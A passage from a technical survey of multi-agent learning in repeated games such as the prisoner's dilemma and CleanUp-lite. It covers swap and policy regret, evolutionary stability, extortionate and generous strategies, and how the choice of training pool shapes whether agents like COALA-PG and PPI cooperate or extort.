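The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. Suppose the shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 5, while Right's stays at 0 and Mid's falls to −500. After the shaper switches to Bottom, Left's total drops below Right's within about five rounds. Mid is now the best reply, but its total doesn't reach Right's until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, each worth 2 to the shaper, and the shaper averages about 0.99 per round over the whole game.

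The learner has almost no regret, because no single move repeated throughout would have earned it more than about 0. However, it would have gained about 495 points if it had played Mid each time it played Right. Swap regret includes this loss because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret.

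A shaper gains no lasting benefit from leading such a learner through a series of phases, as M-FOS does with naive learners. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that the shaper does best in the long run by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without this protection there is a game in which a shaper can earn more. The protection can take a long time to have an effect (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026), and it requires stronger conditions in games with hidden information or several stages.

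Low swap regret doesn't prevent extortion when the learner chooses strategies for whole matches. The shaper can commit to an extortionate strategy whose best reply is full cooperation. As matches get longer, the shaper's Stackelberg value approaches 4.33, the limit on extortion calculated earlier. The learner can guarantee itself at least the payoff from mutual defection, but not a fair share of the gains from cooperation.

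In the prisoner's dilemma, two players that both keep swap regret low over single moves have no reason to change. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), a player that abandons such a rule while its opponent keeps it can secure its Stackelberg value. In this game, that value is the 1 point a round that both players already get from defecting.

### No opening suits every opponent

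Even when opponents respond to past moves, an agent may have to choose before it can tell which opponent it faces. Suppose it might meet either of two players, both of whom cooperate in the first round. One, Grim, cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. The other, a contrarian, cooperates forever if the agent defected in the first round and otherwise defects forever. The table shows the agent's highest possible average payoff over a long game after each first move.

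| Agent's opening | Against grim | Against the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 |

The agent loses 2 a round if it opens with defection against grim, and 4 a round if it opens with cooperation against the contrarian. If it cooperates first with probability c, its expected losses are 2(1 − c) against grim and 4c against the contrarian. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at c = 1/3, so even the best mixture has an expected loss of 4/3 a round against either opponent. The agent can often tell which opponent it is facing by the second or third round, but it can't undo its opening move.

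An agent that aims only for mutual cooperation has a similar problem. Its target against the contrarian is only 3, so a wrong opening loses it 2 a round in either case. Its best choice is to toss a coin, which loses 1 a round on average.

An opponent that gives way only to players who start out tough would behave like the contrarian. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) gives an example with two more familiar opponents, grim and always-cooperate. The agent can't tell them apart without defecting at least once, and that defection ends cooperation with grim for good. With Axelrod's payoffs, never defecting gives up 2 a round against always-cooperate, while defecting once gives up 2 in every later round against grim. The conflict arises only if the agent wants to exploit an unconditional cooperator rather than accept 3 a round from it.

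Ordinary regret doesn't measure what a player loses by opening badly. An agent that defects against grim in every round has no regret, because defecting is the best move against the defections that follow. To address this, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defined policy regret, which compares the player's result with what another sequence of moves would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted to it.

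They also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. In their proof, the opponent picks a move that the player has probability p of playing first. If the player opens with that move, the opponent sets the loss in every later round to 1, and otherwise to 0. The player's expected loss is then about p per round, while repeating any other move would have led to no loss. When the player has two moves, the opponent can pick one with p at least one half.

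The problem can arise even without permanent grudges. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers partners who can still be won over after any history, although it may take longer after many mistakes. One example is a player that always makes the best reply to its partner's average past behaviour. After 1,000 misleading rounds, it may need a similar number of better ones before it changes course. The paper proves that in some games with three or more moves, for any strategy an agent uses, there is a partner of this general kind against whom it does worse than the best of a fixed set of candidate strategies.

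These results apply to any agent, including a neural network, because they don't depend on how the agent chooses its moves. But they describe the worst case, and an agent may know something about its likely opponents. In the first example, opening with cooperation is better on average whenever fewer than one opponent in three is a contrarian. A network learns an estimate of this proportion from its training pool, and will choose badly if the opponents it meets later are very different. Reliable information about an opponent's past games would also help, since the agent would no longer have to use its opening move to find out what kind of opponent it faces.

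### Goals that an agent can meet

Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that a player can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last few moves. The player divides the game into blocks, repeats one move throughout each block, and gives each block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if the block were a single round. If the blocks are much longer than the opponent's memory, most of each average reflects how the opponent responds to that move.

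Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 20 rounds, a block of cooperation earns an average of 3 per round, or 2.85 if the previous block was defection. A block of defection earns 1.2 per round after a block of cooperation and 1 otherwise. The same kind of algorithm that learned to defect when choosing move by move will therefore learn to cooperate when choosing block by block. It learns more slowly, because policy regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, while ordinary regret grows as T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, policy regret is about 10,000 with blocks of about 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary regret.

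Some memory-one policies fall outside this guarantee, because they respond to their own last move as well as the agent's. Grim can be written as a memory-one policy, but a single defection by the agent affects everything it does afterwards. Win-stay, lose-shift also carries information forward indefinitely. Without errors, it cooperates exactly when the agent has defected an even number of times so far.

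Low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that when both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on the last few moves, both also have low policy regret. Two such learners can therefore defect throughout and still have low regret and low policy regret. Neither could have earned more by always cooperating, because the other would have kept defecting.

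This earlier work compares a player only with one that repeats a single move. Liu and colleagues let the comparison strategy respond to the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret in this stronger sense. But low regret still can't be guaranteed in the worst case unless the players respond similarly to similar histories, and the calculation is difficult even then. One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms assumes access to a powerful optimiser, another minimises a simplified form of the regret, and a third needs opponents that change slowly.

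For an agent facing an unknown opponent, Powers and Shoham recommend a set of goals that one algorithm can meet:

- Safety means earning nearly as much as the agent can guarantee itself against anyone, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.
- Compatibility means that two copies of the agent do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Mutual cooperation, at 3 each, would satisfy this in the repeated game.
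- Targeted optimality means earning nearly as much as the best reply would against any opponent in a stated class.

Their algorithm, Manipulator, starts with a period of exploration and coordination. It then either plays a best reply to the opponent's apparent strategy, offers a deal and punishes any departure from it, or follows a default learning rule. If its average payoff falls below the safe level, it switches to a strategy that protects that level. Powers and Shoham proved that it meets all three goals when the target class is opponents that respond only to the last k rounds. They also require that the opponent either responds only to the agent's moves or always has some chance of making each move, which excludes opponents that would punish an early move forever.

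The exploration can take a very long time. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are four possible histories after one round, 1,024 after five and over a million after ten. Rare responses make exploration even slower. Suppose an opponent forgives a cooperating agent with probability 0.001 each round, and then cooperates for as long as the agent does. The agent would have to be exploited for about 1,000 rounds on average before discovering this, and would score about 1,000 points less than if it had defected. It would then need another 500 rounds of mutual cooperation to make up the difference.

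Powers and Shoham tested Manipulator over 200,000 rounds and averaged the results of the last 20,000, whereas one lifetime in the tournaments of Lee and colleagues lasted 1,000 rounds. Manipulator had the best self-play results of the algorithms they tried, but a simpler strategy did better in the prisoner's dilemma. That strategy always offered a deal and waited longer for the opponent to accept.

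Later work kept this approach. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) made the class of opponents an explicit part of the criterion. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010), which proposes its own algorithm, describes the 2007 algorithm as the only one then known to meet all three goals against opponents with limited memory in any repeated game.

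A frozen memory-one policy that always has some chance of making either move belongs to this target class. An opponent that is still learning usually doesn't, because its weights can preserve the effects of moves from thousands of rounds ago. A recurrent network that keeps its memory between matches is outside the class for the same reason. Safety still applies to these opponents, so an evaluator can reasonably require an agent to average nearly 1 against anyone over a long game, but not to make nearly the best reply to every possible learner.

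### Why retaliation can disappear from a cooperative population

The strategies an agent meets can also change because successful ones spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if selection removes any different strategy that appears in small numbers. This happens when the newcomer earns less than the established strategy in games against the established strategy, or when the two tie in those games and the newcomer earns less in games against newcomers.

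Tit-for-tat fails this test against always-cooperate. In a population of these two strategies, no one ever defects and everyone earns 3, so being willing to retaliate doesn't change anyone's score. Always-cooperate can then spread or disappear by chance, which is called neutral drift. In a population of 100 under neutral drift, the line of a single unconditional cooperator has a 2% chance of growing to 50 members before it dies out.

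Suppose always-cooperate has reached a share x of the population. In long matches, a rare defector earns 5 against each unconditional cooperator and about 1 against each tit-for-tat player, for an average of

5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

This exceeds 3 when x is above one half, and defection then spreads. In 20-round matches, the defector earns 1.2 against tit-for-tat, which lowers the threshold to about 47%.

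Cooperation can return after defectors spread, because they drive out unconditional cooperators faster than they drive out tit-for-tat players. When only tit-for-tat and always-defect remain, with 20-round matches, tit-for-tat scores higher once it makes up about 3% of the population. Another period of drift follows the return of cooperation. If checking the opponent's last move lowers a player's payoff even slightly, selection helps unconditional cooperators spread, and *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how populations of tit-for-tat players can then end up defecting.

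Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the future matters enough. For any such strategy, some situations never arise when it plays itself. A newcomer that behaves differently only in those situations earns the same as everyone else. A second newcomer can then create those situations and give the first an advantage over the original strategy.

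For example, tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earns the same as tit-for-tat in a cooperative population. If a few suspicious players enter, who defect in the first round and then copy their opponent's last move, tit-for-tat trades retaliation with them endlessly and averages 2.5, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and earns nearly 3. Selection then favours the more forgiving strategy. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) studies how populations leave an equilibrium in this way, through a newcomer that has no advantage itself but allows another to invade.

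Occasional mistakes can break the ties, because they create situations that would otherwise never arise. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) examines a stronger form of stability with such mistakes, in which a strategy must repel every rival whose share of the population is below a single substantial threshold. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) proves that some conditional strategies are evolutionarily stable in a group game where players contribute to a shared benefit, if mistakes happen but are rare enough.

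Mistakes don't help every conditional cooperator, however. With one error in a hundred moves, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.96 among tit-for-tat players, who average only 2.25 with each other in the long run, so selection favours players that don't retaliate. Win-stay, lose-shift resists unconditional cooperators better, because after defecting on one by accident it keeps defecting. But with the same error rate and Axelrod's payoffs, always-defect averages 2.985 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages 2.95 against itself. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, always-defect averages only about 2.5, and win-stay, lose-shift can resist it. Whether a cooperative strategy is stable can therefore depend on the error rate and on a single payoff.

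The theorem is about populations of copied strategies, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network in training. Most networks also choose partly at random, so no situation is completely ruled out. But something similar to neutral drift can still occur. It did in the LOQA agents of Aghajohari and colleagues, which became less likely to retaliate once they rarely met defection. An agent can therefore lose its defences without its self-play score falling.

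### Extortion and generosity under selection

As shown earlier, two fixed extortioners earn only 1 each. This low payoff matters a great deal in a population where extortioners often meet, but little to a player with one permanent partner. Earlier studies had found extortion unsuccessful, and *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies, which forgive defectors, dominate evolving populations.

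Like extortionate strategies, generous strategies fix a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, but they measure it from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. For example, a strategy that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD (its own move first) keeps its shortfall from 3 at twice its opponent's. It therefore loses more than its opponent when cooperation breaks down, but two generous players still earn 3 each.

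The table gives the row player's long-run average payoff when this strategy and the extortioner described earlier play each other and two simple strategies. The extortioner's gain over the mutual defection payoff is three times its opponent's.

| Strategy | Against extortioner | Against generous | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.2 | 3.73 | 1 |
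| Generous | 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1.89 | 5 | 1 |

The extortioner beats the generous player 2.2 to 1.4 when they meet. But in a population of only these two strategies, the generous one has the higher average payoff whatever their proportions, so extortioners can disappear. A generous player earns 1.4 against an extortioner, where another extortioner would earn 1, and 3 against another generous player, where an extortioner would earn 2.2.

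This result depends on which strategies are present. If the only alternative is always-cooperate, extortion persists, because the two strategies have equal average payoffs when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population. A rare defector in that mixture would average 3.22, compared with about 2.52 for everyone else, so the mixture would not last once defection was possible. Among defectors, generous players earn more than always-defect only when they make up over one sixth of the population, whereas tit-for-tat needs a much smaller share.

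The mathematician Ethan Akin calls a strategy good if no opponent can earn 3 or more against it in the long run unless both players earn exactly 3. For a memory-one policy that always continues mutual cooperation, let a, b and d be its probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD, with its own move first. With Axelrod's payoffs, the policy is good if

b < 1.5(1 − a) and d < 1 − a

Tit-for-tat and the generous strategy in the table both meet these conditions. A version of tit-for-tat that forgives each defection with probability f meets them only if f is below 1/3. Win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails the second condition, since always-defect averages exactly 3 against it when nobody makes mistakes. Checking these conditions takes little computation for a frozen memory-one policy, but a recurrent network would need a different test.

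Being good doesn't prevent neutral drift, because unconditional cooperators also earn 3 in a generous population. A generous population is more vulnerable to this drift than a tit-for-tat population. A defector earns 1.89 against the generous strategy, so defection becomes profitable once unconditional cooperators make up about 36% of the population, compared with half when the rest play tit-for-tat. Selection can therefore favour generosity over extortion and still leave cooperation open to a later collapse.

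Extortion may instead succeed when players stay in fixed pairs, as in the long laboratory experiment discussed earlier, where people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs don't play one another there, and a person who accepts less isn't replaced by someone tougher.

The same may be true of a deployed neural agent. The evolutionary argument assumes that strategies meet opponents at random, including their own kind, and that those with higher average payoffs spread. A shaper that trains only against naive learners never meets its own kind, so it never loses payoff by extorting it. Extortion would also persist if new, exploitable partners kept arriving. If an agent meets only unconditional cooperators and generous players, the extortioner in the table earns more than the generous strategy when unconditional cooperators make up more than about 52% of its matches.

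### Which learning rules selection favours

Selection can also act on how players learn. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, modelled players who repeatedly compare their current move with the alternative while the other player's move stays the same. A player switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the payoff it would gain by switching and β is its sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0, it switches half the time regardless of payoffs, and at high β, it nearly always takes the better move. Over a longer timescale, players with higher average payoffs leave more descendants, who inherit their β with occasional small changes.

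In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity kept increasing. A more sensitive learner defects more often and does better than a less sensitive opponent, so its trait spreads, even though everyone becomes worse off. Under the paper's formula for two equally sensitive players, the average payoff falls from 2.25 when sensitivity (β) is 0 to 1.67 at β = 2 and 1.21 at β = 5. These figures are on Axelrod's payoff scale, converted back from the model's scale, where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1.

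Couto and colleagues found exceptions where the temptation to defect against a cooperator was small. Occasional cooperation could then encourage the other player to cooperate often enough to make it worthwhile, and sensitivity settled at a finite level. In Snowdrift, where each player would rather the other did the work, the less sensitive player could earn more. It sometimes abandoned the outcome it liked less, and the more sensitive player then adjusted in its favour.

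These learners consider one move at a time, like the no-regret learners above. Selection can have different effects when strategies are conditional. When Couto and colleagues let players choose between tit-for-tat and always-defect, selection could increase sensitivity without limit, bring it to a finite value or split the population into two types, depending on how much the players valued the future. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) found that learning only from one's own payoff is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. Selection favoured learning rules that also gave weight to the other player's payoff, because such a learner can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish opponent.

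Neither model trains neural networks, and their evolving traits correspond only loosely to the learning rates, exploration bonuses and reward functions that developers choose. But developers keep the settings that give good results, which is a form of selection. If they judge each agent by its own return against opponents that learn one move at a time, they will tend to keep the agents that defect most reliably. If they judge agents over long games against opponents with conditional strategies, cooperative learning rules can earn higher returns.

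## Training so that cooperation carries over to new opponents

The training pool also selects for certain behaviour, because training strengthens whatever earns reward against the opponents in it. M-FOS and SHAPER did not yield in Chicken, most likely because their naive training partners always yielded to them. In two studies of the prisoner's dilemma by overlapping teams at Google, the same learning algorithm produced extortion, mutual defection or cooperation, depending almost entirely on which opponents were in the pool.

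### Crediting a move for what it teaches

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG. It came last in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, where they had to enter a version trained only on naive learners. Like SHAPER, a COALA-PG agent is a single recurrent network whose memory lasts for a whole trial of many episodes. SHAPER improves by trying random variations of its weights, whereas COALA-PG uses a policy gradient, which makes each move more or less likely according to the reward that followed it.

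The difficulty is deciding which rewards a move helped to cause. A naive learner usually plays several games in parallel against the shaper and then makes one update from all of them. Until that update, a move affects only its own game. After the update it affects every game, because it has slightly changed the learner's policy. With B parallel games, COALA-PG gives a move in game b this credit:

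credit = (1/B) × (reward still to come in this episode of game b + reward in all later episodes of all B games)

Suppose there are 16 parallel games and the shaper retaliates in one of them, where it immediately loses 1 point. If it retaliated in all 16, the learner's next update would bring the shaper 3 more points per game over the rest of the trial. Retaliating in one game has about a sixteenth of that effect, or 3/16 of a point per game, which adds up to 3 points across the 16 games. COALA-PG credits the move with (−1 + 3)/16 = +0.125, so retaliation becomes more likely.

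An ordinary policy gradient counts only the rewards from the game in which the move took place. It credits the move with −1 + 3/16 = −0.81, so the shaper learns to stop retaliating. The M-FOS rule, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its published code, averages later rewards over all the games but gives the current episode its full weight, so it also gives −0.81. This error grows with the number of games the learner uses for each update. COALA-PG also sums the adjustments from the parallel games instead of averaging them, because the effect of any one move shrinks as the learner's batch grows.

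A partner that is also a shaper keeps its weights fixed throughout a trial, so the parallel games don't affect one another. COALA-PG uses the ordinary policy gradient against such a partner.

### From extortion to cooperation

To explain why shapers cooperate, Meulemans and colleagues first used memory-one policies, for which they could calculate every gradient exactly. A player gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. These are Foerster and colleagues' payoffs with 2 added to each.

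Shapers trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from pure defection. The equations for zero-determinant extortion fitted the policies from 64 training runs far better than they did 64 random policies.

A shaper can move away from pure defection by cooperating with probability q after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated, while still defecting in all other cases. By cooperating, the learner loses 1 point immediately and gains 2q on average in the next round. Even a small q weakens the learner's incentive to stop cooperating, and the shaper gains 2 points whenever it defects on a cooperator. At first, the gradient changes only q among the shaper's five probabilities. Cooperating after mutual defection, for example, would reward the learner for defecting.

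When two such extortioners were then trained against each other, they moved towards full cooperation. The best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate, and a player that is still learning will move towards its best reply. Two fixed extortioners, as noted earlier, earn only 1 each on Axelrod's scale because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection.

The table shows this for two copies of the earlier extortioner, whose gain is three times its opponent's. It gives long-run averages with Axelrod's payoffs, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

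| Change | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| B does the same | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A always continues mutual cooperation | 1.76 | 2.02 |

Each change raises the payoff of the player who makes it. It raises the other player's payoff by more, but a learner that follows only its own reward would still make it. Neither player has to anticipate the other's learning at this stage. Each is in effect a naive learner facing an extortionate policy.

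The last step was to train shapers in a group with both naive learners and other shapers. Playing naive learners moves a shaper from defection towards extortion, and playing other shapers moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Over 32 runs, the mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. In the shaper-only groups, no partner changes its policy during a trial, so an agent that always defects cannot learn from experience that reciprocity could teach a partner to cooperate.

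Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent always does better with some reciprocity against the naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues started agents at a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation, the agents soon learned to shape naive learners and later to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either. Agents that started with it moved to a policy that shapes naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with one another.

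The two influences can act one after the other. The extortioners in the second step met each other only after they had finished training with naive learners, and the self-play curriculum of M-FOS follows the same order. A permanent mixture probably has the advantage that agents keep practising retaliation, because each new naive learner reintroduces defection.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt LOLA

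LOLA agents learn to cooperate even though they don't train against naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by the imaginary learner in LOLA's formula. This learner starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy and takes a few naive steps. After one step, it still behaves much like the real opponent, so LOLA's gradient contains both an incentive to shape a learner and an incentive to cooperate with an opponent that won't yield. After 20 steps, the imaginary learner has yielded, and only the incentive to extort it remains.

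Experiments by Meulemans and colleagues fit this account. Across 64 runs, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. To find out whether the low-earning agents had just learned to defect, they froze one that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, so the frozen policy was extortionate. Two such agents earned little together because both played extortionately.

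Mixing the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the result. LOLA needed none of it when looking one or two steps ahead, but at 20 steps the ordinary gradient made up 60% of the mixture. A longer look-ahead can therefore make a shaper better at exploiting learners but worse at cooperating with other shapers.

### The same pool with neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues then tested whether the result holds for recurrent networks that learn from sampled games. Each trial consisted of 20 episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, each 10 rounds long, with 16 games in parallel. In the mixed pool, four shapers trained together, and each played a naive learner in 75% of its trials and another shaper in the rest. The shapers weren't given their partner's type. The results come from five runs.

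| Training pool | What COALA-PG agents learned |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | To extort naive learners |
| Other shapers only | To defect |
| Both | To cooperate with other shapers and extort naive learners |

Against a naive learner, the shaper kept defection low at the start of the trial and exploited the learner towards the end. Its cooperation with other shapers therefore didn't extend to weaker partners, even though those partners made up three-quarters of its training. Mixed training changes whom a shaper exploits. An evaluator who tested this shaper only with other shapers would call it cooperative.

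The credit rule mattered as much as the pool. Agents that used the M-FOS rule or the ordinary policy gradient defected against each other in the same mixed pool. Agents trained with M-FOS had cooperated in earlier work, but they used simple policies and learned from exact returns rather than sampled games.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent together, still with naive learners in the pool. The two cooperated, earning 0.850 and 0.853 a round, where full cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. This is encouraging because M-FOS agents defect among themselves, so the M-FOS agent must have learned cooperation from a partner that used a different method. But the two agents trained together, so we can't tell from this result how either would act with a partner it had never met. Meulemans and colleagues left out a match with LOLA. They expected COALA-PG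 to extort LOLA too, since LOLA updates as often as a naive learner and COALA-PG would have seen many complete LOLA training runs.

The naive learners were also less varied than you would expect from their number. They had the same network architecture as the shapers, all used a single learning rate, and each started from one of ten fixed sets of weights. A new opponent with a different learning rate would fall outside this pool.

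### Cleaning a river and picking apples

The second test was CleanUp-lite, a small version of a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent environments. Two players move on a 5-by-4 grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point to whoever picks it. At each step, an apple grows with probability 2/3 if the river contains one patch of dirt, 1/3 if it contains two, and 0 if it contains three. The game starts with three patches.

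New dirt appears with probability 0.35 at each step, so the players have to clear about one patch every three steps to stop dirt from building up. Each would rather pick apples while the other cleans. A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away, with a 90% chance of freezing them for five steps.

COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners got the learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The agents exploited the learners less severely than in the prisoner's dilemma, and the learners earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the other methods. A cleaner river produces more apples for both players, so even an unfair division can leave the learner better off.

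In the mixed pool, again with 75% naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less often than when they trained only with naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues did not repeat this experiment without naive learners, so the evidence that both kinds of partner are necessary comes only from the prisoner's dilemma.

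The naive learners in this pool started each trial as copies of the current shapers, because untrained learners would have learned too slowly. This makes the pool easier to build but also makes it depend closely on the agents being trained. Training each shaper took over 300 billion steps in CleanUp-lite, compared with about 1.2 billion rounds in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Adapting to an opponent within one match

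In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pool needs naive learners. They might be unnecessary if in-context learning makes a recurrent network shapeable in the same way as a learner that updates its weights.

They used the same payoffs, in matches of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with five probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents didn't know whom they were playing and had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

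Very few of these fixed opponents directly reward learning to cooperate. In a long match, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of randomly drawn memory-one policies. The random opponents must instead be useful because they differ so much that no single fixed way of playing does well against all of them, so an agent has to learn to identify its opponent and adjust.

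Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and others with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict the whole course of a match, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 further rounds for each option, then raises the probability of choosing the option with the higher simulated return.

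PPI changes the policy gradually, since an advantage of 10 points in simulated return raises the odds of a move by only about 10%. The agent plays 20,000 matches this way, retrains the network on all its matches so far and repeats both steps 30 times.

Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. Neither method includes a shaping term or a model of the opponent's learning rule, and neither divides agents into naive learners and shapers.

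Weis and colleagues then changed the pool in two ways, and both changes led to mutual defection. In one experiment, they removed the fixed opponents. For PPI, they also pretrained the network on random sequences of moves instead of matches between random memory-one policies. The change in pretraining can't fully explain the defection, because A2C wasn't pretrained and defected too.

In the other experiment, they kept the fixed opponents but told the agent whom it was facing. It received a fixed opponent's exact action probabilities, or a row of zeros if the opponent was a learning agent. With this information, the agent can choose its best reply without having to discover it during the match, and can treat other learners as a separate case. Its training with fixed opponents then has little influence on how it plays against learners. The agent was given both the fixed policies and the identity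 of the learners, so the experiment doesn't show whether just labeling the learners would do the same damage.

### Testing each link in the explanation

Weis and colleagues argue that adapting within a match makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, and that two such agents push each other towards cooperation. They tested the two claims separately.

In the first experiment, an agent trained only against fixed memory-one policies. When it later played particular strategies, it switched to the best response during the match, which confirms that training against varied opponents produces in-context adaptation.

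They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would get from full mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, which means the victim could earn at most 0.5. The A2C agent's play followed an irregular pattern, so it may have found a weakness specific to that network as well as a general form of extortion.

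Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a match, each agent's pressure led the other to cooperate more. The weight updates then strengthened this behaviour, and the PPI agents reached cooperation. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back to mutual defection. The researchers attribute this collapse to unstable training, but the reason may be that the agents no longer met any fixed opponents.

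The same pattern appeared partway through ordinary training with the mixed pool. Two learning agents each tried to extort the other at the start of a match, then cooperated more as the match went on. Against fixed opponents that didn't reciprocate, the agents mostly defected. A learning agent in this pool is therefore both a learner and a shaper. It adapts within a match like a naive learner, and training over many matches adjusts its weights to exploit the other agent's adaptation.

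### What "robust" means in these results

Weis and colleagues describe the cooperation in the mixed pool as robust. It appeared in ten training runs and with two learning algorithms. They did not test the finished mixed-pool agents with opponents from outside training in the main experiments or the appendix.

The agent tested against particular fixed strategies had trained only against fixed policies from the same memory-one family. Nobody paired finished agents from separate runs, matched a PPI agent with an A2C agent, or trained a new exploiter against an agent from the mixed pool. The experiments therefore establish only that this kind of training reliably produces cooperation between agents that learn together.

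Their mathematical results don't fill this gap. Weis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, PPI has resting points at which further training would not improve the agents' predictions. If the predictions are perfect at such a point, each agent is playing a best reply to what it believes. But those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that actually arise. Mutual defection can therefore be a resting point, because an agent may wrongly expect the worst possible payoff from cooperating and so never try it. A cooperative agent may also be wrong about a type of opponent it has never met.

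### The cost of adapting

An extortioner can exploit an agent that moves to its best reply by choosing a strategy whose best reply favors the extortioner. But when the agents in these experiments had no need to adapt to their opponents, they ended up defecting against each other. An agent's readiness to adapt also gives other learners a reason to reward its cooperation.

During training, both agents are exposed to this pressure and both keep updating their weights, so neither can keep an advantage for long. Deployment can remove that balance if developers freeze one agent's weights. The frozen agent can still adapt within a match but can no longer learn to resist a new form of pressure, while a newcomer may go on learning against it for thousands of matches. Weis and colleagues found extortion in this situation. Their frozen agent had never trained with other learners, so an agent from the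 mixed pool might resist better. Researchers could test this by training a new opponent against a frozen mixed-pool agent and comparing the scores with 0.9 and 1.25.

Tit-for-tat shows that an agent can respond to its opponent without accepting whatever terms the opponent sets. It never switches to a best reply, so an opponent can't lead it into an unequal arrangement in a long match, but it also misses easy gains, such as those from exploiting an unconditional cooperator. A learning agent would need a similar limit on what it accepts.

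Adding fixed extortioners to the training pool is unlikely to teach an agent to refuse extortion. Refusing a fixed extortioner only lowers the agent's reward, so training would teach it to give in. The pool would need extortioners that reduce their demands when refused, and the agent's training objective would have to cover enough rounds or episodes for it to benefit from the lower demands. Neither study tested such a pool.

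### Choosing what goes into the pool

Meulemans and colleagues used 75% naive learners and Weis and colleagues used 50% fixed opponents. Both compared their mixture only with pools that lacked one kind of partner, so the best proportion is unknown. The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on past copies, exploiters and self-play. Each rating applies to the failure named in its row, and there is weaker evidence that any of these choices helps with entirely new opponents.

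| Training choice | Failure it addresses | Cost or risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix other shapers with naive learners, or other learning agents with varied fixed policies | Agents trained only with each other defect, and shapers trained only on naive learners extort | Much more play, and COALA-PG agents still extort naive learners | Good for the prisoner's dilemma, where both Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues removed partners and lost cooperation; limited elsewhere |
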